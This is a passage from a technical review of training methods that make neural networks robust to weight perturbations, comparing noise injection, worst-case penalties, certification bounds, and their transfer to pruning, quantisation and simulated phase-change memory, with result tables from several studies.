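| Ordinary | 91.3% | 61.1% | 99.1% | 76.6% | 80.9% | 57.2% |
| Dropout | 92.4% | 71.7% | 98.1% | 87.6% | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| AMP | 91.3% | 60.6% | 99.4% | 73.4% | 80.8% | 59.9% |
| AWP | 92.4% | 82.6% | 99.2% | 80.3% | 82.4% | 64.0% |
| Noise injection | 92.0% | 87.8% | 99.3% | 94.4% | 81.3% | 67.4% |
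| Worst-case penalty | 92.1% | 86.0% | 99.1% | 86.2% | 82.5% | 73.4% |
| Both | 91.9% | 89.4% | 99.1% | 94.9% | 81.5% | 72.7% |

The penalty alone protects much better than ordinary training, but at this noise level noise injection beats it on two of the three tasks, including by 8 points on ECG. Noise injection also takes less compute, since it needs no search. Adding the penalty to noise injection raised accuracy by 5.3 points on speech, 1.5 on clothing and 0.4 on ECG. For random hardware errors, the worst-case penalty looks more useful as an addition to noise injection than as a replacement.

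On the clothing and ECG tasks, Büchel and colleagues ran AWP without its attack on the inputs. AWP then differs from their method mainly in using the task loss instead of the divergence for both the attack and the training. It did worse by 3.4 and 5.9 points, which suggests that comparing outputs helps. Their experiments do not include the penalty of Isik and colleagues, which combines the divergence with random noise, so it remains unclear how much the worst-case search contributes.

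Each chip keeps one draw of its errors, so the lowest accuracy in any draw matters too. On the clothing task at ζ = 0.5, it was 42.5% after ordinary training, 76.3% with the penalty, 84.4% with noise injection and 86.8% with both. Noise injection again beat the penalty on ECG, with 82.8% against 60.8%, but on speech it reached only 53.5% against the penalty's 60.9%. Training against the worst perturbation does not necessarily give the best result on the least accurate of a few hundred chips, because random errors are far from the worst case.

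Büchel and colleagues' measurements only partly support their conclusion that their method always found flatter regions of the loss than the others did. Along random directions, the average slope of the test loss on the clothing task was 0.34 after ordinary training, 0.048 with the penalty and 0.033 with noise injection. Noise injection also gave a smaller slope than the penalty on the ECG task, but a larger one on the speech task. Combining the two gave the smallest slope on clothing and speech.

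Raising β flattened the loss landscape and increased the training loss, as expected from a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The test loss did not rise consistently, so Büchel and colleagues recommend the largest β that still gives good accuracy on held-out data.

### Certifying that an answer cannot change

A gradient search can show that a network is vulnerable, but failing to find a damaging perturbation does not prove that none exists. For an input with correct label c, Weng and colleagues seek to prove that the logit of c stays above every other logit for all weights within ε of the trained ones. The largest ε for which this holds is the exact robustness of that answer. Computing it would take too long in a large network, so they compute a smaller ε for which the logit of c is guaranteed to stay highest.

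Their method encloses each unit's output between two straight lines. A ReLU unit outputs its input y if y is positive and zero otherwise. If the perturbation can put y anywhere between −1 and 3, the output lies between 0.75y and 0.75y + 0.75. Carrying these lines through the layers gives a lower bound on the correct logit and an upper bound on each of the others. If the lower bound is above all the upper bounds, ε is safe and the program tests a larger value. Otherwise it tests a smaller one. Each test halves the range of candidates.

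The linear bounds make this method conservative, because there may be no single perturbation that produces both the lowest correct logit and the highest competing logit. Perturbations in several layers are harder to bound, because the error from one layer is multiplied by uncertain weights in the next. In that case, Weng and colleagues track only an interval for each unit, which ignores the relations between units and gives looser bounds.

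Such certificates suit quantisation, because rounding errors have an upper limit. Weng and colleagues use them to limit how far each layer's weights can move when training a quantised network, and report better accuracy on new data than with methods that ignore sensitivity to weight changes. If the limits come from single-layer certificates, they can guide training but don't guarantee the finished network's answers, because a certificate for changes in one layer doesn't cover changes in all layers at once.

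Gaussian noise fits this framework less well because its size has no upper limit. Among 11 million weights, a few will typically move by more than 5σ, so ε would have to exceed 5σ for every weight to cover a typical draw. The certificate would also have to hold for every combination of signs.

Büchel and colleagues also computed interval certificates for their speech and ECG networks. Their method gave more provably correct answers than ordinary training or noise injection, but only for ζ below 0.0005. In the random tests, the same networks remained useful at ζ = 0.5, a thousand times as large. Part of this difference arises because random errors do less harm than the worst ones, and part because interval bounds are loose. In a spiking network, if a unit's interval includes the firing threshold, the bound can't determine whether the unit fires.

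### Bounds that become training losses

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, derive a bound with an explicit formula, which they can add to a training loss. They assume a fully connected network without biases. Its activation function must be non-negative, must never decrease, and must never enlarge the difference between two inputs. ReLU meets all three conditions. If each weight in layer N of an L-layer network can move by up to ε, the gap between the logits of labels i and j changes by at most

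ε ‖z‖₁ · R_{N+1} · … · R_{L−1} · ‖W_i − W_j‖₁.

Here z is the input to layer N, and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values. R_k is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any unit in layer k, and W_i and W_j are the last layer's weights for the two labels. Each output of layer N changes by at most ε‖z‖₁, and each later hidden layer multiplies the largest error by at most R_k. Multiplying by the last factor then gives a limit on the change in the gap. If layer N is the last layer, the limit is 2ε‖z‖₁, which equals the 10.24 in the earlier example.

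When all layers change, the bound has one term per layer and uses the largest inputs that each layer could receive. Tsai and colleagues write this total as η and train on

cross-entropy + λ · (largest η over the wrong labels) + μ · Σ_k (R_k + C_k),

where C_k is the largest sum of absolute weights leaving any one input of layer k. The second term limits the damage that perturbations can do on the training data.

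The third term comes from a generalisation bound on the share of new inputs that some allowed change to one layer could make the network misclassify. With high probability, this share is at most the corresponding share of training inputs, counted with a safety margin, plus terms that shrink as the training set grows. One of these terms is proportional to ε and to a product of the layers' R and C values, so keeping those values small should help robustness carry over to new data.

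Tsai and colleagues tested the loss on MNIST with a four-layer network of about 111,000 weights, which they attacked with 200 steps of gradient ascent on the task loss. Each added term improved accuracy under attack on its own, and the best combination roughly doubled the area under the curve of accuracy against attack strength compared with ordinary training. With 1,000 training examples, a larger μ also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy under attack. An ordinary penalty on the absolute values of the weights did not help in their comparison, although they suggest that it should work as well.

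Their loss needs no search, so training takes about as much computation as usual. Simply training on the attacked task loss was not effective in their tests, unlike the adapted AWP of Büchel and colleagues. After 2-bit quantisation, the network trained with their loss lost about a third as much accuracy as the ordinary network.

The product of R values makes the bound very loose in deep networks. In a layer with 512 inputs and weights of typical size 0.05, R is about 26. Ten such layers multiply the bound by about 10¹⁴, although in practice errors of opposite sign largely cancel. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the error term grows so quickly through the layers that only small perturbations are practical. The bound can't certify a large model, but a penalty can still be useful when its value is a poor estimate of the damage, because lowering it also lowers the true sensitivity.

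### Bounds for larger networks

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications*, avoid multiplying layer norms by measuring the sensitivity of the whole network at once. If the logits can change by at most L_w times the length of a weight perturbation, then any δ that changes a correct answer must satisfy

margin ≤ √2 · L_w · ‖δ‖,

where the margin is the gap between the correct logit and the next highest. This holds for any architecture and for changes in any number of layers, provided that L_w is a true upper limit.

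They also give an exact formula for the shortest change to one layer that produces a chosen output. The formula applies when one can compute backwards from the output to that layer. In a five-layer network on a toy problem, gradient training found changes to the fourth and fifth layers that altered the answer and were 6% to 7% longer than the formula's minimum. No successful change was shorter than the minimum.

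Evans and Tanner applied the general bound to magnitude pruning of a ResNet-18, using a single CIFAR-10 image. The bound guaranteed that the network's answer would stay the same with 10% of the weights pruned, but not with 11%, and the answer changed at 17%. They had trained this network to change its answers after pruning, so a normally trained one might have tolerated more pruning. The percentages make the bound look tighter than it is, because magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero first. With a margin of 2.55 and an estimated L_w of about 564, the bound covers perturbations of length up to 0.0032. The perturbation from the pruning that changed the answer had a length of 0.091, about 29 times as great.

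Even the guarantee at 10% depends on an estimate. Evans and Tanner compute L_w from the derivatives of the logits at the trained weights, but those derivatives could be larger at nearby weights. A proof would need an upper bound on them over every set of weights the perturbation could reach.

Evans and Tanner then extended the analysis to the language model Phi-2 and to low-rank compression, which replaces a weight matrix with a lower-rank one that takes fewer numbers to store. Using a linear approximation to the model, they estimated that its matrices could be reduced from their full rank of 2,560 to about 1,900 without changing the outputs on the validation examples. With the more cautious bound, the estimate was about 2,100. They describe the linear version as a tool for sensitivity analysis, not a formal certificate. The cautious estimate isn't a proof either if its L_w comes from derivatives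 at the trained weights, and both estimates apply only to the examples examined.

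## From Gaussian noise to pruning and quantisation

Magnitude pruning and rounding change weights in fixed ways, usually by far more than the certificates for large networks can cover, so only experiments can show whether training on Gaussian noise protects a network against them. Isik and colleagues took the ResNet-18 they had trained on CIFAR-10 with the output-divergence penalty and noise of σ = 0.006, removed 90% of its weights by magnitude pruning (a *sparsity* of 90%), and measured its accuracy without retraining.

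| Training | Before pruning | 90% pruned | 90% pruned, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Penalty, σ = 0.006 | 95.6% | 95.0% | not reported |

The ordinary network lost 4.9 points, while the one trained with the penalty lost 0.6, even though its training never included pruning. The last column is from a separate experiment, in which Isik and colleagues retrained the pruned ordinary network for 20 passes through the data. The penalty did about as well as this retraining.

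However, the evidence is thin, since it comes from one network at one sparsity and one noise level, with no measure of the spread between runs. The test is also mild, because the ordinary network is still 90% accurate with a tenth of its weights. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Isik and colleagues report results with noisy memory but none with pruning. As in their other tests, they do not compare their method with noise injection alone.

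### The size of the pruning perturbation

Isik and colleagues suggest that pruning resembles noise because it changes only weights that are already small. *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning* (2019) also treats magnitude pruning as a kind of noise injection, in which the noise is either permanent or absent. Its experiments with temporary pruning and Gaussian weight noise support the analogy, but they measure accuracy on new data, not whether a network trained on one kind of noise withstands the other.

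Many small weight changes can add up to a large perturbation. The ResNet-18 has about 11.17 million weights, so training noise with σ = 0.006 has a length of about 0.006 × √11,170,000 ≈ 20. Pruning sets about 10.05 million weights to zero, changing each by its own value. This perturbation is shorter than the noise only if the root-mean-square size of the removed weights is below 20/√10,050,000 ≈ 0.0063. If the weights were normally distributed, this would require the root-mean-square size of all the weights, w_rms, to be below about 0.008. Isik and colleagues do not report the length of the pruning perturbation.

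The length of a perturbation is a poor guide to the damage it does. Doubling the weights of the batch-normalised layers roughly doubles the length of the pruning perturbation but not its damage, while the training noise keeps its length of 20. Pruning can therefore damage two networks equally even if its perturbation is shorter than the training noise in one and longer in the other.

The angle by which a perturbation turns the weight vector does not depend on scale. With millions of weights, Gaussian noise is almost perpendicular to the weight vector, so the tangent of the angle is σ/w_rms. For pruning, the tangent is √(a/(1 − a)), where a is the removed weights' share of the squared length ‖w‖². The following table applies these formulas to three possible weight distributions. The Laplace distribution has more weights near zero, and more very large ones, than the normal distribution.

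| Distribution of the weights | a at 90% sparsity | Angle | Noise with the same angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 56% | 48° | σ = 1.13 w_rms |
| Laplace | 40% | 40° | σ = 0.82 w_rms |
| Top tenth holds 90% of ‖w‖² | 10% | 18° | σ = 0.33 w_rms |

With σ = 0.006, pruning rotates the vector less than the training noise does if w_rms is below 0.005 in the first case, 0.007 in the second and 0.018 in the third. Whether pruning is a small perturbation therefore depends on how unevenly the network's weight is spread, and training can change that spread.

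The direction of a perturbation matters as well as its size, because pruning always moves weights towards zero. Suppose a unit receives 100 inputs, all equal to 1, through small weights of 0.005. Pruning these weights lowers the unit's input by 0.5, whereas Gaussian noise with σ = 0.005 typically shifts it by 0.05, because most of the errors cancel. If half of the weights were negative, pruning would leave the sum unchanged. These combined effects depend on the off-diagonal Fisher entries, so training on random noise gives no direct protection against pruning small weights whose effects add up.

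### Batch normalisation after pruning

Pruning also tends to make a layer's outputs smaller. After training, batch normalisation uses stored averages from the unpruned network, so it doesn't correct the shrinkage, and later layers receive weaker signals than they did in training.

In *CrAM*, Peste, Vladu and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They pruned the network in one step, then re-estimated the stored averages from 1,000 training images without changing the remaining weights. For an ordinarily trained network, re-estimating the averages raised accuracy from 46.4% to 68.9% at 70% sparsity and from 2.0% to 52.0% at 80% sparsity.

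Isik and colleagues do not say whether they re-estimated these averages. If they did not, some of the ordinary ResNet-18's loss may have been equally easy to repair, and the penalty's advantage may come partly from making the network less sensitive to outdated averages. Retraining for 20 passes would normally update the averages too, so we cannot tell how much of its benefit came from changing the weights.

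Peste and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a method that prunes it to 95% sparsity at every training step. At 90% sparsity, its accuracy was 93.6% with the old averages and 95.5% with new ones. Isik and colleagues report 95.0%, which lies between these figures. If they kept the old averages, that would be remarkable for a network trained without pruning, although the two groups' training settings differ. The natural first control would be to re-estimate the averages for both of Isik and colleagues' networks, which would take minutes.

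### Possible causes

If the penalty's advantage survives this control, one explanation is that the penalty has made the outputs less sensitive to weight changes, including those made by pruning. Isik and colleagues propose this explanation.

A second possible explanation is that training has changed the distribution of the weights, so that the 90% removed matter less to the output. The penalty is lower when disturbing a connection does not affect the output. Connections to a unit that later layers ignore meet this condition, and weight decay would then pull their weights towards zero. Flat minimum search had a similar effect, leaving many weights and units unused. *Weight Concentration Regularization for Improving Pruning Robustness Under High Sparsity* (2025) uses a training penalty that directly concentrates magnitude in a small subset of weights and pushes the rest towards zero.

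The third is better separation. If the correct logit is further above the others, the same disturbance changes fewer answers. Accuracy would then fall less after pruning, even if the logits moved as much as in an ordinary network.

These explanations predict different results in the following comparisons between a network trained with the penalty and an ordinary one.

| Comparison | Lower sensitivity | Changed distribution | Better separation |
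|---|---|---|---|
| Add random noise that turns both weight vectors by the same angle | logits move less | logits move equally | logits move equally, but fewer answers change |
| Prune both until they lose the same share of ‖w‖² | advantage remains | advantage disappears | advantage remains |
| Prune both, but count only images with equal clean margins | advantage remains | advantage remains | advantage disappears |

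The first two comparisons should match the networks layer by layer, since networks with equal totals can still differ greatly in individual layers. Margins also need a common scale, such as the overall spread of each network's logits, because doubling all the logits doubles the margins without changing any answers. The advantage may have more than one cause, in which case it would shrink in several comparisons without disappearing in any.

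One could test whether the direction towards zero matters by deleting about half of the smallest weights, chosen at random, and doubling the rest. Each weight would still change by its own size, but the weights would no longer shrink systematically. Running all these tests on a third network, trained by noise injection with the same σ, would show what the comparison of outputs adds.

### Pruning networks trained with SAM

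Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) also perturbs the weights during training without pruning them, so studies of it offer some related evidence. This evidence about the penalty is indirect, because SAM trains on the task loss at the perturbed weights and never compares the perturbed network's outputs with the clean network's.

Na, Mehta and Strubell (2022), in *Train Flat, Then Compress*, compared SAM with the ordinary optimiser Adam for fine-tuning BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million weights. They used eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and the question-answering test SQuAD. In their main experiment, they alternated training and pruning for up to nine rounds. Each round removed another 10% of the original weights, reset the rest to their values from before fine-tuning and trained them again. At sparsities from 40% to 90%, depending on the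 task, the networks trained with SAM scored 0.7 to 2.4 points higher than those trained with Adam on all nine tasks. On QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same, pruning to 90% sparsity lowered the score from 89.2% to 85.4% with SAM and from 89.1% to 83.0% with Adam.

These networks could recover through further training after each round of pruning. For a more direct test, Na and colleagues pruned fully trained networks in one step, without retraining them, on four of the tasks. Accuracy barely fell up to about 30% sparsity with either optimiser, and beyond that the networks trained with SAM kept their accuracy to higher levels of sparsity.

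Part of SAM's benefit seems to come from which weights it leaves small. Na and colleagues recorded which weights survived pruning under SAM and under Adam, reset them to their values from before fine-tuning and trained them with Adam. On RTE, a small test of textual inference, accuracy was 70.2% with the weights that survived under SAM, 63.7% with those that survived under Adam and 54.9% with a random selection. All three networks had the same starting values and final optimiser, so the advantage must come from the choice of weights. On the three other tasks, SAM's selection beat Adam's by only 0.1 to 1.1 points.

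This resembles the changed-distribution explanation, though SAM does more than shrink weights. Na and colleagues set weight decay to zero for both optimisers. They also tried Adam with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, which encourages small weights. The penalty sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and it did not match SAM.

It is less clear that flatness is the cause. Na and colleagues repeated the experiment on the GLUE tasks with stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from several points in training and often leads to flatter regions. After pruning, the networks trained this way did better than those trained with Adam on all eight tasks. Na and colleagues also measured sharpness, the largest rise in the loss within a small neighbourhood of the weights. The pruned networks from weight averaging were sharper than Adam's on four of the eight tasks at the middle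 of the three neighbourhood sizes tested. Na and colleagues avoid strong claims about flat minima in general.

SAM's benefit looks small when pruning greatly reduces accuracy. The table below gives the accuracy of the ResNet-50s that Peste and colleagues trained on ImageNet and pruned in one step. They re-estimated the normalisation averages in every case and gave the ordinary network twice as many passes through the data, to match the computation used by the other methods.

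| Training | Unpruned | 50% sparse | 70% sparse | 80% sparse | 90% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.2% | 75.9% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 8.6% |
| SAM | 77.4% | 76.5% | 71.9% | 60.2% | 18.3% |
| CrAM | 77.3% | 77.2% | 77.0% | 75.8% | 74.7% |

At 80% sparsity, SAM raises accuracy by 8 points, but the network is still 17 points below its unpruned accuracy. At 90%, the sparsity at which Isik and colleagues tested their ResNet-18, the network is nearly useless with or without SAM. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network still works fairly well after such pruning, so a result there is weak evidence of how the output-divergence penalty would perform on ImageNet.

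Peste and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT-base on SQuAD and found almost no benefit from SAM. After one-step pruning to 50%, the model scored 81.0 with SAM and 80.0 with Adam; at 60%, it scored 33.4 and 32.5. Na and colleagues saw a clearer benefit, but on other tasks and with a SAM perturbation five times as large.

Random noise has produced mixed results too. *FlipOut* (2020) reports experiments that combine gradient noise during training with magnitude pruning. The noise slightly lowered accuracy at sparsities up to 98.44%. At the highest sparsity tested, it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 by 2.6 points and lowered that of a DenseNet-121 by 2 points. These results are only weak evidence against Isik and colleagues, because gradient noise accumulates in the weights from step to step, unlike the fresh perturbations used in noise injection.

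### Training on pruned copies

The last row of the ImageNet table shows how much more a network can withstand if its training includes pruning. CrAM stands for compression-aware minimisation. The version in the table lowers the loss

L(w) + max_{‖δ‖≤ρ} L(C(w + δ)),

where L is the task loss and C is an operation that prunes the weights. Like the loss of Isik and colleagues, it has one term for the clean network and one for a perturbed copy, but the second term is the copy's task loss. Each training step approximates the maximum as follows.

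1. Compute the gradient of the loss for the clean network.
2. Move a copy of the weights a short distance along this gradient, which raises the loss.
3. Prune the copy to 50%, 70% or 90% sparsity, chosen at random.
4. Compute the gradient of the pruned copy's loss for the weights that remain.
5. Add the two gradients and update the original weights.

After a single training run, users can prune the network to several sparsities. At 90% sparsity, its accuracy is 74.7%, close to the 75.3% of the best method in Peste and colleagues' comparison. That method needs a separate training run for each sparsity.

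This protection often fails when a network is pruned more heavily than it was in training. Peste and colleagues trained versions of BERT-base on SQuAD with a single sparsity instead of a random one.

| Sparsity in training | Unpruned | 50% sparse | 60% sparse | 70% sparse | 80% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.9 | 88.3 | 84.6 | 25.3 | 8.3 |
| 60% | 88.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 75.7 | 10.2 |
| 70% | 88.8 | 87.8 | 87.0 | 86.9 | 33.9 |
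| 80% | 88.4 | 86.9 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 84.7 |

Each version keeps nearly all of its score up to the sparsity used in training and collapses within 20 percentage points above it. If robustness to moderate pruning does not carry over to heavier pruning, robustness to Gaussian noise at one sparsity can't be assumed to extend to others. Isik and colleagues give a single figure, at 90% sparsity, so results at a range of other sparsities are needed as well.

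One experiment gives some evidence that other perturbations can help against pruning. Peste and colleagues trained a small ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with and without step 2. When training used 50% sparsity, the networks differed little after pruning to 50%, but after pruning to 90%, accuracy was 71.1% with step 2 and 56.7% without it. When training used 70% sparsity, the accuracies at 90% were 80.8% and 72.6%. When training included sparsities up to 90%, the difference shrank to 0.1 points. An extra perturbation can thus protect against heavier pruning than was used in training. Step 2 follows the gradient, however, so the experiment does not show that random noise would do the same.

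The size of the perturbation may also need to change as pruning proceeds. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) argues that when SAM keeps a fixed radius during gradual pruning, the average change per weight can shrink as sparsity rises, weakening SAM's effect at high sparsity. But if the implementation normalises the gradient over only the surviving weights, the same radius is spread over fewer weights, so each of them changes more.

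### Patterns and whole units

Removing individual weights saves memory but often little time, because processors work most efficiently on regular blocks of numbers. Some Nvidia chips can use a *2:4 pattern*, in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, to run faster. *Structured pruning* removes whole units, attention heads or layers, which leaves a smaller network of the usual kind.

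Pruning in a 2:4 pattern and pruning whole units both force the removal of some large weights. The 2:4 pattern removes two of every four neighbouring weights, so if three of them are large, at least one large weight is removed. For normally distributed weights, the pattern removes about 13% of the squared length of the weight vector, compared with 7% when the smallest half of all the weights is removed. In Peste and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, removing half the weights without a required pattern lowered the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 by 1.3 points, while the 2:4 pattern lowered it by 11.2 points, to 66.1%. Accuracy under the 2:4 pattern was 69.4% after training with SAM and 77.0% after training with a version of CrAM that uses such patterns during training. Isik and colleagues' argument that pruning changes weights only slightly is weaker for these patterns and fails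 for whole units, whose weights may be of any size.

Na and colleagues used structured pruning to remove 95% of BERT-base's weights in whole units while training the network to match an unpruned teacher. Final accuracy was 0.1 to 1.1 points higher on four tasks when the teacher had been trained with SAM instead of Adam. Only the teacher's optimiser differed, and the pruned network went through many passes of further training, so these gains do not show that flatness protects a network when units are removed.

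### Rounding

Rounding resembles Gaussian noise more than pruning does, because its errors go in both directions. If the allowed values are s apart and the errors are evenly spread, the errors have a standard deviation of about s/√12. This matches training noise of σ = 0.006 when s is about 0.021. A layer whose largest weight has magnitude 0.15 then needs 15 values, which fit in 4 bits.

But zero is usually one of the allowed values, so rounding sets every weight with magnitude below s/2, here about 0.01, to zero, which is the same as pruning it. If the layer's weights were normally distributed with a root-mean-square size of 0.01, about 70% of them would be set to zero. Rounding to a few bits can therefore add noise to the larger weights while pruning the smaller ones, and a network with many weights near zero may tolerate both.

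Peste and colleagues tested 4-bit weights on ImageNet. They fine-tuned ordinary networks for 10 passes, using either SAM or a version of CrAM that rounded the weights of its perturbed copies.

| Network | Ordinary | SAM | CrAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, before rounding | 69.8% | 70.5% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-18, 4 bits | 66.2% | 67.1% | 69.3% |
| ResNet-50, before rounding | 76.1% | 76.9% | 76.7% |
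| ResNet-50, 4 bits | 74.1% | 74.8% | 75.8% |

The networks fine-tuned with SAM were 0.7 to 0.8 points more accurate than the ordinary ones before rounding and 0.7 to 0.9 points more accurate after it, so SAM improved their accuracy without making them more robust to rounding. CrAM reduced the accuracy lost to rounding from 3.6 to 0.8 points in ResNet-18 and from 2.0 to 0.9 points in ResNet-50.

Na and colleagues got a better result for SAM when they rounded BERT-base to 8 bits. The networks trained with SAM lost fewer points than those trained with Adam on all eight GLUE tasks. The difference was large on MNLI, another test of inference (1.2 points lost with SAM and 6.2 with Adam), and on RTE (2.2 and 10.8), but small on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement (4.2 and 4.5). The networks trained with Adam also varied much more from run to run, with a standard deviation on MNLI of 4.0 points,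 compared with 0.1 for SAM. The method rounds the signals between layers as well as the weights, so SAM may have helped partly by making those signals easier to round.

Tsai and colleagues trained on a bound and Kadambi trained on rounded weights, so their quantisation results do not test transfer from random noise either. Isik and colleagues leave quantisation to future work, although they could test it without new training by rounding the weights of their existing ResNet-18 to different numbers of bits.

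## From Gaussian noise to analogue hardware

Device noise is random, so it resembles Gaussian training noise more closely than pruning or rounding does. Isik and colleagues tested whether networks trained with the output-divergence penalty and Gaussian noise also withstand the errors of phase-change memory. Like most tests in this area, theirs was a simulation built from measurements of real cells.

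### How device errors depart from the Gaussian model

Device errors depend on the stored value. *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* gives a formula, fitted to measurements of phase-change cells, for the standard deviation of the programming error in microsiemens:

σ_P = 0.263 + 1.965u − 1.173u²,

where u is the target conductance as a fraction of the largest one. The error is 0.26 at u = 0, 0.45 at u = 0.1 and 1.06 at u = 1. A weight one-tenth the size of the largest therefore has less than half the absolute error but more than four times the relative error.

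This dependence can make the errors of real devices less harmful than Gaussian noise of a typical size. In Joshi and colleagues' simulations of a ResNet-34 on ImageNet, the network was more accurate with value-dependent errors than with Gaussian noise of 3.8% of W_max on every weight. They suggest this is because many of its weights use low conductances, where the errors are smaller.

How the memory stores small weights determines whether errors change their signs. Isik and colleagues simulate cells that can each hold a negative or positive value, so an error larger than the weight can reverse its sign. In-memory computing chips usually use a separate device for each sign and leave the unused one near zero conductance. A programming error can then change the weight's size but is unlikely to reverse its sign.

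Drift also depends on the stored value. In the drift model in *Hardware-aware training*, the exponent ν averages 0.049 for the largest conductances and 0.1 for those below about 1% of the maximum. After a year, the largest conductances keep about 50% of their value and the smallest about 24%, so one correction factor per layer can't restore both.

Some devices are stuck at one value, and the controller can't change it. A device stuck at zero has the same effect as pruning a random weight, while one stuck at its maximum can add a very large error. In simulations of 11 networks retrained for analogue hardware, even the most sensitive network tolerated 0.27% of devices stuck at zero. But as few as 0.02% stuck at the maximum or at random values noticeably reduced the accuracy of some large image classifiers. Gaussian noise changes every weight a little, so it is a poor model of these rare, large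 errors.

In the same simulations, programming errors, which stay the same for every input, did slightly more harm than short-term read noise when both caused the same average error in the layers' outputs.

### The memory model of Isik and colleagues

Isik and colleagues measured over 1,000 cells at each of 31 pulse strengths, on an array of about a million cells. They interpolated between the 31 levels to get a mean and a spread for every input, and rescaled inputs and outputs to between −1 and 1. The spread describes variation from cell to cell. The model has no time variable, so it leaves out drift.

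They could correct the non-linear mean response only for inputs between −0.65 and 0.75. They multiply each weight by a scale factor α and shift it to fit this range. After they correct the mean and average over r cells, the error in the recovered weight has standard deviation

σ(w) / (α√r),

where σ(w) is the spread of a single cell for that input. Doubling α therefore reduces the error as much as using four times as many cells.

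*Sign protection* stores each weight's sign as a separate digital bit. The analogue cell then holds only the magnitude, which takes up half as much range, so α can double. Doubling α alone cuts the number of cells needed by a factor of four. Sign protection reduced the number needed for about 94% accuracy by a factor of 16, so the remaining factor of four presumably comes from avoiding sign errors.

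*Adaptive mapping* uses a larger α for small weights. Without it, a few large weights would set the scale for all the others. In the ResNet-18, Isik and colleagues classed 5,650 weights as large and the other 11,168,312 as small. *Adaptive redundancy* gives the large weights more cells. Since so few weights are large, this adds at most 0.02 cells per weight on average. Another version also gives extra cells to the weights with the largest empirical Fisher entries.

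The quoted number of cells per weight leaves out the three digital bits that record each weight's sign, size class and sensitivity class. At two bits per cell, these take another 1.5 cells. Full protection with one analogue cell therefore takes about 2.5 cells per weight. A 32-bit digital weight takes 16, so the reduction is about 6 times, not the 16 times that Isik and colleagues claim. Compression could reduce the number of extra cells, since only about one weight in 2,000 is large, but the sign bits would hardly compress.

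### Results with simulated phase-change memory

The following table compares ordinary training with the output-divergence penalty. The "mapping" rows include adaptive redundancy.

| Protection of the stored weights | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.006 | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.01 | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, σ = 0.006 | ImageNet, σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 9.9% | 8.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
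| Signs | 9.7% | 10.3% | 10.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Mapping | 27.7% | 81.8% | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Mapping, sensitivity | 36.2% | 78.9% | 86.7% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Signs, mapping | 90.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 66.0% | 69.2% | 69.0% |
| Signs, mapping, sensitivity | 94.95% | 95.03% | 95.03% | 68.8% | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| No noise | 95.1% | 95.6% | 95.5% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% |

Isik and colleagues report the lowest ImageNet results as numbers between 0.001 and 0.006. These are probably fractions, since guessing among 1,000 classes gives an accuracy of 0.001, or 0.1%. The table converts them to percentages.

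Without protection, the penalty has no effect, because the errors are far larger than the noise used in its training, which had a σ of at most 0.01. An unprotected ResNet-18 with 64 cells per weight has an accuracy of 27.1%. This is between the accuracies of an ordinarily trained one under Gaussian noise of σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.02, so the error with 64 cells is roughly equivalent to a σ in that range. With a single cell per weight, the error is eight times as large, equivalent to a σ of about 0.08 to 0.16.

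The penalty helps most with mapping but no sign protection, where it raises CIFAR-10 accuracy from 27.7% to 86.2%, but the baseline is uncertain. In a separate comparison of protection schemes, Isik and colleagues report 58.0% for the ordinary network with the same protection and one cell per weight. With signs protected too, they report 94.4% rather than 90.6%. The table above does not state the number of cells, but its ImageNet baselines and its fully protected CIFAR-10 baseline match their results for one cell. With the higher baselines, the penalty's gains would shrink from 58.5 points to 28.2 without sign protection, and from 4.2 points to 0.4 with it.

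With full protection, the ordinary network is within 0.2 points of its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the penalty has almost nothing to recover. On ImageNet, every network stays close to chance unless the storage uses both sign protection and mapping. Even with full protection, the ordinary network is 7.8 points below its clean accuracy, and the penalty recovers 1.6 of those points. When sensitive weights get no extra cells, the loss is 10.6 points and the penalty recovers 3.2.

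In that second setting, using two cells per weight instead of one raises the ordinary network's accuracy by 4.2 points, so the penalty provides most of this gain without using extra memory. Its benefit partly overlaps with that of giving sensitive weights extra protection. Separately, the two methods add 3.2 and 2.8 points, but together only 4.4.

The penalty therefore matters when the remaining errors are large enough to damage an ordinary network but not much larger than the training noise. Isik and colleagues aimed for this range by basing the training noise on the α and r they planned to use in storage. The noise used to train the penalty networks was about the same size as the errors expected in storage, but did not have the shape of device noise.

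These gains probably do not come from larger weights, which can protect a network from fixed-size noise. If Isik and colleagues set α separately for each network, doubling all of a network's weights would halve α and leave the relative error unchanged. Extra training is harder to rule out on ImageNet, because they did not compare the retrained penalty networks with a ResNet-50 given the same number of extra passes of ordinary training.

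### Training with hardware noise models

Joshi and colleagues also matched the size of their training noise to the hardware, but not its shape. They programmed 10,000 phase-change devices to each of 11 levels and used the median spread to set the strength of the Gaussian training noise. They tested the trained networks in simulation by giving each weight an error with the spread measured for its level.

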